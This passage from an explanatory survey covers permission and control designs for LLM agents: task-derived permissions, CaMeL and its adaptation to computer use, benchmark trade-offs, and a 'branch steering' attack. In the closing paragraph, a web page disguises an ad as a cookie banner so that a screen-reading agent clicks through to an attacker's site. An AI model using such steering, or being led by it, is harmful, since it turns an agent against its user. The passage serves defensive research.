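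PAuth avoids much of the work of setting limits by deriving them from the task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes basing permissions on several sources, with rules about what each may determine. For example, a user's request could determine where to send a report, but text in a document could not. The combined permission can only narrow the user's existing permissions. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but someone still has to write the rules for each source.

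Even well-written limits can rule out work that people want done. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system that completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's creators say that many of the tasks required moving data in ways no secure policy would permit. The system must then either refuse the task or ask the user for an exception, which brings back the approval prompts these systems were supposed to reduce.

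### Open-ended tasks

"Pay Bob $100" is easy to turn into a capability because the request names the action, the payee and the amount. "Sort out my travel for the conference" is harder because it might involve the user's calendar, her employer's travel rules, several booking sites and a payment of unknown size. A system that fixes the agent's authority at the start has to guess what the task will need, while one that adds authority along the way resembles step-up authorisation.

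CaMeL is especially hard to apply to agents that control a computer through its screen. They normally look at the screen after every action to decide what to do next, while CaMeL requires a plan before the agent has seen anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model prepare for many possible situations, such as a cookie banner appearing or a browser already being open.

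| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL adapted to computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Conditional branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of each plan consisted of fallback steps that the agent didn't use on a given run. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, even though its planner never sees the screen. Still, few people would want an assistant that failed so much more often than those models.

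An attacker can also exploit a fixed plan without adding steps, by influencing which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, a web page can show an advertisement that looks like one. The model that reads the screen mistakes the advertisement for a banner, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies can specify whether the agent may send a file to a stranger, but they are hard to apply to clicks, because a click at a certain point on the screen could close a banner, delete a file or buy a plane ticket.
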